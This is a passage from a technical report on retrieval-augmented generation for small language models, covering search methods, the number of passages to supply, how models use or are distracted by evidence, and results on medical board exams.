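- IDF(t) is the weight of the word, which is high for rare words. It equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word.

In an invented corpus of 10,000 passages, where "megacolon" occurs in 10 and "patient" in 6,000, the two words have weights of 6.9 and 0.5. One match on "megacolon" therefore counts for more than thirteen matches on words as common as "patient". Each further occurrence of a word in a passage adds less than the one before. With k₁ at 1.5 and a passage of average length, three occurrences count 1.67 times as much as one, and the total can never exceed 2.5 times as much.

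BM25 works well for exact terms such as drug names, part numbers and section numbers, but it fails when the question and the document use different words. The board-exam question about the woman with colitis never mentions megacolon, so the most useful word in the right passage adds nothing to that passage's score.

### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can match texts that share no words. It compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d by cosine similarity:

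cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the similarity depend only on their directions. For q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For q = (3, 4) and d = (−4, 3), it is 0. Real embedding vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

A passage can be similar to the question without containing the answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy for a patient's question about whether poison ivy is contagious, and Llama 3.1 8B included some of this material in its answer. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about AbISCO-300, a substance that strengthens vaccines. The vector-based search returned text about AbISCO-100, and Qwen3 8B (2025) could not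 give the mechanism. Similar product names may have nearly the same vector even when the correct answers differ.

General embedding models worked better than specialist ones on medical documents in two studies. Phuong and colleagues took ten questions that Llama 3 8B (2024) had mostly answered wrongly and built a store from an exam review book's explanations of those ten. GTE-Qwen2, a general embedding model, ranked the right explanation first for nine questions, while a version of BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text, did so for four. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the similarity of the answers was 0.169 lower with the specialist Bio_ClinicalBERT than with a small general model.

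Medical models designed for search did better, but had no clear advantage over general ones. Sultana and colleagues found that MedEmbed and the general model BGE differed by only 0.1 points of exam accuracy on average. Kim and colleagues replaced the medical search model MedCPT with a general one and saw no consistent change in accuracy. Training a model to match questions to passages probably matters more than medical vocabulary. Size may matter too. GTE-Qwen2 has 1.5B parameters, more than ten times as many as BioBERT.

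### Fusion, reranking and rewritten questions

Since word search and embedding search fail in different ways, many systems combine them. Their scores are not comparable, because a BM25 score has no upper limit and cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

fused score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

The sum runs over the lists. A passage ranked first in one list and fortieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026. A passage ranked fifth in both lists scores 2/65 = 0.031, so it ranks higher overall. The constant 60 keeps a single first place from outweighing moderate agreement between the two methods.

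Reranking adds a slower, more careful comparison. An embedding model encodes the passages before anyone asks a question, so the encoding cannot depend on the question. A cross-encoder is a network that processes the question and one passage together and returns a relevance score. Running it on a whole corpus would take too long, so the system applies it only to the best candidates from the first search.

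Sultana and colleagues tested these steps one at a time on the 1,273 MedQA test questions. Most runs used Med42 8B (2024), a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training. Their search collected up to 150 candidate passages and gave the model the best six, with a limit of 1,200 tokens. The table shows the average effect of each step across otherwise identical set-ups.

| Step | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in run time (seconds) |
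|---|---|---|
| Reranking with a cross-encoder | +1.35 | +107 |
| Rewriting the question as a search query | +0.91 | +451 |
| Restricting the search to the most relevant book sections | +0.03 | −21 |
| Adding BM25 through rank fusion | −1.85 | +3,080 |

These effects are all small, and the 95% confidence interval for a single set-up is more than five points wide, so the steps might rank differently on another exam. The best combination, embedding search with reranking and rewriting, scored 60.49%, compared with 55.54% closed-book. Asking the same model to reason step by step without documents gave 59.70%, though it took almost four times as long.

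Fusion lowered accuracy in all four comparisons included in its average. The loss was largest, at 3.8 points, when the system used neither rewriting nor reranking. Exam questions describe patients at length, so BM25 probably matched details of the patient's story instead of the medical point. Fusion may well work better for short questions that contain exact terms.

Rewriting deals with this problem directly. In one example, the model turned a long story about a boy whose asthma gets worse in spring into "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator", which uses the terms of an immunology textbook. To produce these terms, however, the model must already know roughly what the case is about, so search quality also depends on the knowledge stored in its parameters.

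Kim and colleagues used each model's full closed-book answer, including its reasoning, as the search query. In one pediatric case, the model's first guess was parvovirus, so the search focused on parvovirus and missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. Small models make more wrong guesses like this, so this method probably hurts them more.

Despite this risk, the small model gained the most overall. Kim and colleagues combined the rewritten queries with a filter, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the experts' judgments to discard irrelevant passages. If the filter discarded every passage, the model answered closed-book. In the break-even formula, a good filter raises m toward a, which lowers the hit rate retrieval needs to break even. The table shows the gains over closed-book accuracy on 2,374 medical questions.

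| Model | Plain search (points) | Rewriting and filter (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Plain search narrowed the gap between the 8B and 70B models by 1.4 points, and the improved search narrowed it by 4.0. Better search therefore moved the results toward claim (c), that a small model can match a large one when both have the documents. GPT-5.4 did worse with either kind of search than without retrieval, presumably because it had already learned most of the useful information in the passages.

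In a check on 27 clinical cases, the filter raised the share of relevant passages among the top eight from 41.7% to only 53.7%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage rose from five to six.

### How many passages to supply

The number of passages in the prompt, usually written k, affects the hit rate and evidence use in opposite ways. A larger k makes it more likely that the right passage is included, but it also surrounds that passage with more irrelevant text. The following invented values show how an optimum can arise:

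| Passages (k) | Hit rate h | Accuracy on hits u | Accuracy on misses m | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 82% | 50% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 55% | 78% | 46% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 70% | 68% | 42% | 60.2% |

Yang and colleagues measured this dilution in their combustion test. Accuracy was 87.3% when the prompt contained only the source text and about 70% when the search returned five segments that included the source text.

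Li and colleagues found an optimal number of passages in two specialist domains, using Qwen3 8B to answer the questions. They searched 986 papers on catalytic materials and 813 on adjuvants, the substances that make vaccines more effective, and gave the model one, three, five, seven or nine passages. The score measures how closely the answer resembles the reference answer, on a scale up to 100.

| Passages (k) | Materials | Adjuvants |
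|---|---|---|
| 0 (closed-book) | 57.50 | 53.58 |
| 1 | 60.22 | 60.01 |
| 3 | 61.14 | 60.63 |
| 5 | 60.38 | 60.78 |
| 7 | 60.31 | 60.48 |
| 9 | 60.70 | 60.59 |

Three passages were best for materials and five for adjuvants, but in both domains the first passage brought most of the gain, and the scores for three to nine passages differed by less than one point. *RAGalyst* (2025) tested Gemma 3 4B (2025) with one to ten passages in three domains, and correctness also tended to peak at three to five.

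The best number of passages depends on the rest of the system. For example, retrieving more passages does less harm once a filter has removed most of the irrelevant ones. With Kim and colleagues' filter, the gain from retrieval generally kept growing as they raised the limit from 1 passage to 64, whereas without the filter it stayed small at every setting.

The scoring rule matters too. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a pilot with 50 questions, 609 articles and three large commercial models, including GPT-5. When scoring required both a correct answer and the correct evidence, every model did best with four passages, even though the search had placed the evidence in the top four for only 14% of the questions. When only the answer counted, the models did better with the right articles plus 20 irrelevant ones than with any search result of up to 100 passages, so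 poor search holds back large models as well as small ones.

### The anesthesiology board questions

Phuong and colleagues' August 2026 study of anesthesiology questions covers most of these steps with small models and a professional exam. It also shows how much the results depend on which text is in the store.

They first tuned the system on 46 sample questions from the American Board of Anesthesiology, with Llama 3 8B as the answering model and *Miller's Anesthesia* as the corpus. They tried four embedding models, three numbers of retrieved passages (4, 8 and 12) and many settings for the randomness of the model's output. With the best combination, the model answered 33 questions correctly, compared with 26 without retrieval, a gain of 15 percentage points.

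The researchers then tested the same model and textbook on 350 questions from a board review book. Llama 3 8B scored 50.29% (176 correct answers) without retrieval and at most 56.57% (198) with it. Most other set-ups gained between 2 and 5 points. The earlier 15-point gain was probably partly luck, since the researchers had picked the best of many combinations on a test of only 46 questions. Stella, a general embedding model, also overtook the medical one that had done best on that test.

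Most of the gains on the 350 questions were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With four passages and one of the three randomness settings kept from tuning, they detected no difference among the embedding models and the closed-book baseline. At the other settings, an overall test found differences, but few set-ups differed reliably from the baseline in one-to-one comparisons. Stella with twelve passages differed reliably at two of the three randomness settings. The researchers also had Llama 3 8B judge whether the passages were relevant and answer without them if they were not. This gained 2.3 to 4.9 points, less than the best result without the extra step, so an 8B model without special training may not be a reliable filter.

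In a further experiment on three random samples of 100 questions from the same set, the researchers replaced the textbook with the review book's own explanations of the answers, and scores were much higher. With the matching explanation directly in the prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 90%, up from 67% closed-book.

That condition tests how well the model uses a passage, because no search takes place. Each explanation in the review book was written for one particular question, so it in effect gives away the answer. The 90% estimates u and gives no information about h, the chance of finding the needed passage among the thousands in a textbook. A hospital has no store of ready-made explanations for the questions its doctors will ask.

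In a second condition, the system had to find the right text among 263 of these explanations, and Qwen3 8B scored 84%. This search was easy because the store contained a passage tailored to each question. The much larger Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) scored 72% closed-book, 92% with the matching explanation and 86% with the search. When both searched the same explanations, the 8B model was only two points behind, which would be strong evidence for claim (c) if such text were available outside an exam. The 8B model is also newer and reasons step by step before it answers, so the two models differ in more than size.

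The study's abstract reports that Qwen3 32B (2025) significantly outperformed the 72B model, scoring up to 96% compared with 84%. But in the body of the paper, under matching conditions, Qwen3 32B scored 96% and the 72B model 92% with the explanation supplied, and 89% and 86% with the search. The researchers' test found no significant difference between the two models.

They also examined 24 questions that Qwen3 32B answered correctly when given the explanation but incorrectly when it relied on the search. In 19 cases the retrieved passages lacked the key evidence, and in four they contained only part of it. In the remaining case the model had relevant evidence but failed to use it.

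Adding more explanations to the store made the search harder. When the researchers enlarged it from 263 to 537 explanations by adding ones for unrelated anesthesia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 76% to 67% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 80% to 69%. Sun and colleagues saw no such loss when they added encyclopedia volumes to a surgical handbook. Encyclopedia entries rarely resemble a question about anesthesia, as explanations of other anesthesia questions often do.

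## How small models use the evidence they are given

When retrieved passages are added to the prompt, the model may use their evidence, ignore it, or be distracted by the extra text. If a passage contradicts a fact stored in the model's parameters, the answer depends on which one the model uses.

Overall accuracy hides most of the changes that retrieved passages make to a model's answers, because gains and losses cancel. On the 1,273 MedQA test questions, textbook passages raised the score of Qwen 3.5 4B (2026) by only 0.6 points. According to Alkiek and colleagues, the model corrected about 122 wrong answers but changed about 115 right answers to wrong ones.

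### Answers gained and lost on board-exam questions

Alkiek and colleagues had GPT-5 judge, for each MedQA question, whether the five textbook passages stated the fact that determines the answer. They did for 821 questions. The table combines the study's subgroups to show how often each model's answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected, fact present | Right answers lost, fact present | Wrong answers corrected, fact absent | Right answers lost, fact absent |
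|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B (2026) | 55% | 17% | 26% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B (2026) | 62% | 6% | 30% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 E2B (2026) | 50% | 10% | 16% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 56% | 5% | 18% | 26% |
| Ministral 3 3B (2025) | 52% | 9% | 22% | 31% |

When the prompt contained the deciding fact, the models corrected about half of their wrong answers or slightly more. They lost many more right answers to distraction when the fact was missing. In both the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger version lost fewer right answers. GPT-5 judged that the passages would push a reader toward a wrong option on 22% of the questions.

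The models corrected 16% to 30% of their wrong answers even when the passages they were given lacked the deciding fact. Some of those passages contained related information, but small models also change their answers from one attempt to the next. When the researchers sampled five answers to each MedQA development question, Qwen 3.5 2B was right all five times on only 21% of the questions, and Qwen 3.5 4B on 59%. So some of what looks like evidence use or distraction in a test with one attempt per question is chance.

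### Pandey's test of models from 360M to 8B

Sanchit Pandey's *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* reports much worse results. It tests SmolLM2 360M, Qwen 2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B (all 2024) on 1,000 questions. Half came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. The corpus held 500,000 passages of 100 words, about 2% of English Wikipedia. Embedding search returned a passage with the answer among its top five for only 16.3% of the questions. For oracle passages, Pandey searched the same corpus for any passage containing the answer's wording and found one for 756 questions.

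Each model first answered the questions closed-book, which divided them into those it answered correctly and those it did not. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. The table gives the results for the three Qwen models.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions known closed-book | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
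| Accuracy on unknown questions, embedding search | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Accuracy on unknown questions, oracle passage | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Accuracy on known questions, embedding search | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Accuracy on known questions, oracle passage | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

With an oracle passage, the 7B model correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it had missed closed-book, but missed 41.6% of those it had answered correctly. For the 1.5B and 3B models, the losses with oracle passages and with ordinary search did not differ significantly. Pandey concludes that at these sizes adding any text causes the losses, whatever its quality.

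The net effect depends on how many answers the model already knows:

net change = share unknown × gain on unknown questions − share known × loss on known questions

For the 7B model with embedding search, this gives

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points

With oracle passages, the net change is 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, a gain of 4.2 points. If the embedding-search rates held on an exam where the model already knew half the answers, retrieval would lower its score by 21.6 points. These rates do not hold on every exam, since Qwen 3.5 2B knew about half of the MedQA answers and textbook passages raised its score by 6.7 points.

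Pandey also classified the models' failures when given oracle passages. For the 7B model, 61% of these failures were replies that had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and 24% were refusals. When asked who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*, the 3B model replied that it could not tell from the context, although the passage contained Andrew Lloyd Webber's name. Rewording the prompt did not help much. On a 200-question pilot with embedding search, the 3B model scored 12.0% when told to answer from the context and 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped, compared with 19.5% closed-book.

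The split into known and unknown questions probably exaggerates both effects. The known group starts at 100% by definition, so anything that changes an answer, including chance, can only lower its score. The unknown group starts at 0%, so its score can only rise.

### Normalized context utilization

Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with two of the same Qwen models. Instead of checking what a model writes, Or measures how far a passage raises the probability it gives to the right answer. For an answer of k tokens, the model's uncertainty is

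S = −(1/k) · Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens of the answer)

S is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer and grows as the probability falls. Calculating it without the passage gives S_prior, and adding the passage to the prompt gives S_post. Normalized context utilization (NCU) is the share of the initial uncertainty that the passage removes:

NCU = (S_prior − S_post) / S_prior

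The NCU is limited to between 0 and 1. If, to invent an example, the average probability per token rises from 10% to 80%, S falls from 2.30 to 0.22 and the NCU is (2.30 − 0.22) / 2.30 = 0.90. Without the limit, the ratio is negative when a passage lowers the probability. It can become enormous if the model was almost certain before seeing the passage. A fall from 99% to 50%, for example, gives −68. The unlimited average for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, −7,779, therefore has little practical meaning.

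The test used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Each model answered with no passage, with the correct passage, with that passage in the middle of irrelevant text, and with a falsified version of it in which an invented name replaced the answer. A model succeeded on a question if the average probability per token it gave the right answer was above 5%.

| Model (all 2024) | Closed-book | Correct passage | Correct passage in irrelevant text | Falsified passage | NCU |
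|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.6% | 95.9% | 95.5% | 34.9% | 0.864 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.9% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 33.1% | 0.864 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.9% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 42.5% | 0.868 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 47.1% | 0.777 |

The 1.5B model did best with the correct passage, and its NCU almost equals that of a model 48 times larger. Or's company funded the work, and Or recommends small models for extracting facts. The test limited answers to five tokens and allowed no reasoning beforehand, so the recommendation does not extend to questions that require reasoning.

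### Why the two tests disagree

The scoring rules account for much of the gap. Closed-book, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was counted as knowing 9.0% of the answers under Pandey's rule and 53.6% under Or's. The question sets overlap only partly, but they don't differ enough to explain a sixfold difference. Or's 5% threshold is easy to pass, particularly for names of several tokens. If a model gives the first token of a three-token name a probability of 0.1% and each later token 99% given the earlier ones, the geometric mean is almost 10%, although the model would almost never start its answer with that name. Pandey's exact matching can be too strict. It marked a reply wrong that gave the right dates for the construction of the Eiffel Tower in a full sentence. Accepting such replies would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

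Pandey and Or also used different passages. Or's came with each question set, while Pandey's came from a 2% sample of Wikipedia, selected by article title without regard to the questions. The article behind each question therefore had about a one-in-fifty chance of being included, yet Pandey found the answer's wording somewhere in the corpus for three-quarters of the questions. Other articles may state the same fact, but many of these passages probably mention "Denmark" or "1889" in an unrelated context, and for those a refusal would be the right response. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed accuracy by at most one point, but that check would reveal little if most of the matches were incidental.

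Pandey and Or also ran the models at different precision. Pandey stored the Qwen models' parameters in 4 bits each to save memory, while Or ran the two smaller ones at 16 bits. Pandey ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, and retrieval lowered its accuracy too, from 24.0% to 17.5% at best, but Pandey never gave that model oracle passages.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three 4-bit models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini 3.8B (2025), on 1,000 questions from the same two sets that Pandey used. Setiawan also scored answers by exact matching, but used passages that annotators had linked to each question and a fixed output format that kept replies short. Across the three models, 56.9% of attempted answers were correct. Pandey's figures imply about 23% for the 7B model over known and unknown questions combined, or roughly 35% if its refusals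 are left out and its wordy answers are accepted. Four-bit storage and exact matching therefore can't fully explain Pandey's lower score, and the remaining difference most likely comes from the passages.

Pandey's result shows that small models from 2024 can lose a lot of accuracy when a prompt contains passages of doubtful relevance, but it is weak evidence that they cannot read a passage that answers the question. Or's result shows that a clear passage raises the probability of the right answer about as much in a 1.5B model as in a 72B one. However, a 95.9% score in Or's test does not mean that the model would write the right answer 95.9% of the time.

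One experiment could show whether Pandey's low accuracy figure comes mainly from the passages or from the models. It would run the same Qwen 2.5 models at 4 and 16 bits on one set of questions, once with passages matched by wording and once with annotated passages. It would score every reply by both exact match and probability, count refusals separately, and have people check a sample of the answers. If exact-match accuracy on unknown questions rose from about 15% to 50% or more with the annotated passages, the passages would explain most of Pandey's low figure. If it stayed low while the probability score remained above 90%, the models would be failing to turn what they had extracted into an answer.

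### Current models with annotated passages

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) ran part of this test on six newer small models. They used 2,000 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions combine two to four facts. The models reasoned before answering, under three conditions: closed-book, with only the annotated paragraphs, and with those paragraphs mixed among others, for a total of ten on HotpotQA and twenty on MuSiQue. The paper scores answers by exact match.

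| Model | HotpotQA: closed-book | Right paragraphs only | Mixed with others | MuSiQue: closed-book | Right paragraphs only | Mixed with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 11.2% | 54.0% | 48.0% | 3.0% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 14.2% | 55.7% | 50.9% | 2.9% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3 14B (2025) | 14.0% | 56.0% | 53.2% | 3.9% | 48.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 13.2% | 56.0% | 53.2% | 3.7% | 49.5% | 38.6% |
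| Qwen 3.5 4B (2026) | 14.5% | 64.7% | 61.8% | 2.6% | 49.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 13.9% | 62.1% | 58.6% | 2.7% | 49.5% | 37.2% |

The closed-book scores are very low, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from the paragraphs. A 4B model can clearly use a passage that contains the answer.

Size made little difference when the prompt contained only the right paragraphs. Qwen3 32B led the 4B version by 2.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.9 on MuSiQue. Its lead grew to 5.2 and 9.0 points when the models also had to pick out the right paragraphs. In this family, extra parameters help more with picking out evidence than with reading it. This suggests that a better search or filter would bring a small model closer to claim (c), matching a large model that has the same documents. The 32B model's lead on MuSiQue may be somewhat understated, because it returned no reasoning text for 39% of those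 questions. The researchers also shortened long MuSiQue prompts, which removed a needed paragraph from 8.6% of the questions and probably explains part of the loss in the last column.

When given only the relevant paragraphs, Qwen 3.5 4B beat Qwen3 32B by 8.7 points on HotpotQA. Newer training therefore seems to help models of a given size use evidence better, but the *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* test found no such improvement in recalling obscure facts.

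### Irrelevant text, length and position

An irrelevant sentence can lower a model's score for the right answer almost as much as a false one. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, had models complete statements such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured the score the models gave the right word before converting scores into probabilities. Adding the sentence "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raised the score for "Berlin" by 4.8. The false claim that the capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6, and an unrelated sentence about computers performing simulations lowered it by 2.3. A drop of 2.3 makes "Berlin" about ten times less likely relative to any word whose score stays the same.

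The researchers traced the effect inside four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the older GPT-2 XL. The models' internal representation of Germany stayed intact. The loss came partly from a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. With the extra sentence in the prompt, these heads shifted some attention to it and contributed less toward "Berlin". Blocking about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text restored an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. Blocking them also preserved most of the benefit of useful passages, because largely different heads handle those.

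Text that resembles the question usually does more harm than random text. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added one distracting document at a time to eleven tests. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B-Thinking (2025) scored 70.0% with no distracting document, 68.0% with a random one and 16.2% with a misleading text that a language model had written for the question. Large models also lost accuracy, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) fell from 87.3% to 37.4%. These misleading texts are probably more harmful than what an ordinary search returns.

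Random text can hurt a model more than misleading text on questions it answers mainly from its own knowledge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a random document lowered the 4B model's score from 66.7% to 39.9%, while misleading text lowered it only to 60.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) lost 2.9 points from the random document. A small model on a science exam may therefore need a rule for leaving retrieved text out of the prompt when the search finds nothing useful.

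*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as the input grew, even when the five models tested could find all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. In Or's test, by contrast, surrounding the correct passage with irrelevant text lowered the score by at most 0.9 points, though the test's 5% probability threshold may be too low to detect a moderate loss of confidence. When Setiawan replaced two of the five passages in each prompt with similar ones that lacked the answer, accuracy on attempted questions fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%.

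*NanoKnow* (2026) tested the small model nanochat with the passage containing the answer placed far from the question, in the middle of the prompt, or right beside the question. The model was most accurate when the passage was beside the question. A retrieval system can get this benefit just by reordering its passages so that the best match comes last, right before the question. Adding a distracting passage lowered nanochat's accuracy in every position.

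### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

When Or falsified the passages, the original answer kept a probability above 5% in 34.9% of cases for the 1.5B model and 47.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Or interprets these figures as the rate at which a model overrides its evidence, and suggests that both size and the safety training of commercial models increase it. But the larger models also answered more questions correctly without passages. Dividing each figure by the model's closed-book score gives about 65% for the 1.5B model, 64% for the 7B, and 76% for both the 72B model and GPT-4o-mini. After this adjustment, the large models still keep the original answer more often, but the commercial GPT-4o-mini does so no more than the open-weight 72B model. The 5% threshold also matters, since a model can give the true answer a 6% probability and still write the false name.

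Following the passage helps when an institution's documents are more current than the model's training data, but it can cause errors when a document is wrong. Setiawan tested the effect of a wrong document by changing the answer in one passage to a plausible wrong answer and adding four passages that lacked the answer. The prompt told the models to decline if the context was insufficient. When the passages lacked the answer, the models almost always declined. With the falsified passage, they answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

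Comparing each reply with the model's closed-book answer, and declining to answer when the two disagreed, cut the 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. This is a basic problem with checking a small model's evidence against its memory, because retrieval is most valuable on the questions where that memory is wrong.

Experiments differ widely in how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they memorized. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies and attributes their different results to the quality of the evidence. In one, which swapped a name inside an existing text, models kept the memorized answer 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent text written to support the new answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. Or's invented names are closer to the name swap, so large models may have rejected some of them because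 they looked wrong.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least persuasive about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this predicted models' resistance to a passage better than the fact's popularity did. This is discouraging for professional use, because institutions would want retrieval to update facts such as revised dosages and amended statutes.

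### Whether reasoning first helps

Models that reason before answering usually make better use of mixed evidence. In the experiment by Li, Shi and Li, deleting the reasoning text before the final answer lowered accuracy for all six models when the prompt contained the full set of paragraphs. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on HotpotQA and by 10 to 15 on MuSiQue, where Gemma 4 E4B dropped from 37.2% to 21.8%.

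A comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) with and without reasoning suggests why. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in 38.4% of the questions where reasoning helped, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In another 27.7%, it had failed to identify the most relevant document. But reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. When Alkiek and colleagues turned on the thinking mode of four small models without adding any text, it corrected the answers to fewer than 7% of the questions that a model had missed on every attempt, after allowing for chance.

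Extra reasoning can also reduce accuracy when the text is misleading. Lee and colleagues found that the more a distracting document resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they became. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) describes models that abandoned a workable line of reasoning after they received documents, then failed to build a new one from the evidence. Asking the models to reason about whether the context was sufficient did little to protect them from Setiawan's falsified passages.

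Models often repeat a conclusion they have already written down, even when the evidence no longer supports it. Li, Shi and Li had models reason from one version of the evidence, then replaced it with a version that supported a different answer. When the models continued from their own reasoning, they repeated the outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of cases. On HotpotQA, Gemma 4 E4B followed the current evidence only 13.6% of the time. That figure rose to 74.2% when the researchers sent the same reasoning and evidence as a new request, with the evidence last. Putting the evidence before the reasoning lowered it by 36.4 points, so the order accounts for much of the difference.

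Instructing Qwen3 14B to check the earlier reasoning against the evidence did not help. The model followed the current evidence in 12.9% of cases with the instruction and 14.1% without it. Having it reason again from the new evidence, with the old reasoning marked as possibly outdated, raised the figure to 86.6% and roughly doubled the text it generated. A system that searches again after a poor first result should therefore let a small model start its reasoning over.

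## Results on medical board and licensing questions

A model's score on a real exam reflects both search errors and reading errors. More of these scores exist for medicine than for any other profession, because board and licensing exams supply thousands of questions with fixed answers and there is a great deal of medical text to search. The results conflict. In one 2026 study, retrieved documents more than doubled the score of Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on cardiology questions. In another 2026 study, they lowered its average score on medical exam questions with each of the four corpora searched.

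### MedRAG, the first large benchmark

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic comparison. Its toolkit, MedRAG, searched 54 million passages from research abstracts, textbooks, a clinical reference work and Wikipedia, and gave each model 32 of them for each question. The 7,663 test questions came from five sets, three of which contain exam questions. The other two, PubMedQA and BioASQ, contain yes-or-no questions about findings in the research literature, though PubMedQA also allows "maybe" as an answer.

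Across the five sets, retrieval raised the average score of GPT-3.5 (2023) from 60.7% to 71.6%, close to the 73.4% that GPT-4 (2023) scored closed-book. Almost nine-tenths of that gain came from the two research sets, where GPT-3.5 rose from 55.1% to 78.8%, above GPT-4's closed-book score of 62.0%. On the three exam sets, GPT-3.5 rose only from 64.4% to 66.7%, which closed 14% of the gap to GPT-4's closed-book score of 81.1%. GPT-4 also improved with retrieval, to an average of 80.0%, so claim (c) failed.

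The choice of corpus strongly affected scores on the research questions. GPT-3.5 scored between 55% and 69% on PubMedQA when the search covered PubMed abstracts, depending on the search method. It scored between 23% and 31% when the search covered StatPearls, a clinical reference work, which was below the 36% it scored without retrieval.

None of these models was small. The smallest, PMC-LLaMA 13B (2023), gained half a point.

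### Cardiology board questions

Tarabanis and colleagues tested 14 models on 449 questions from a question bank that the American College of Cardiology sells to doctors preparing for board certification. They drew the questions at random after removing those with images. Human users of the bank answer about 78% of the questions correctly. The corpus consisted of 109 guidelines and consensus documents from the American College and its European counterpart, published between 2012 and 2024, and 14 textbooks.

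All 14 models improved with retrieval, and the gain was statistically significant for nine. The table shows six of the models. The last column is the gain divided by the share of questions the model missed without retrieval, because a model that already scores 87% can gain at most 13 points.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
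| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 | 46% |
| Mistral Large 2, 123B (2024) | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 | 40% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1, 671B (2025) | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 | 9% |

Claim (a) holds for Llama 3.1 8B, but its 32.6-point gain is misleadingly large. Its closed-book score of 24.9% is about what guessing would produce on four-option questions. Tarabanis and colleagues found that the model favored option A and that this bias disappeared with retrieval. The closed-book score therefore doesn't show what the model knows about cardiology, and part of the gain comes from removing the bias.

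Other exams give a rough idea of how large that part is. Without retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered about half of Kim and colleagues' exam-style questions correctly, and the older Llama 3 8B answered about half of the anesthesiology questions correctly. If the model knows cardiology about as well, about 25 of the 32.6 points came from the repair and only 7 or 8 from the documents. The share of the gap to DeepSeek R1 that retrieval closed would then fall from 53% to about 20%.

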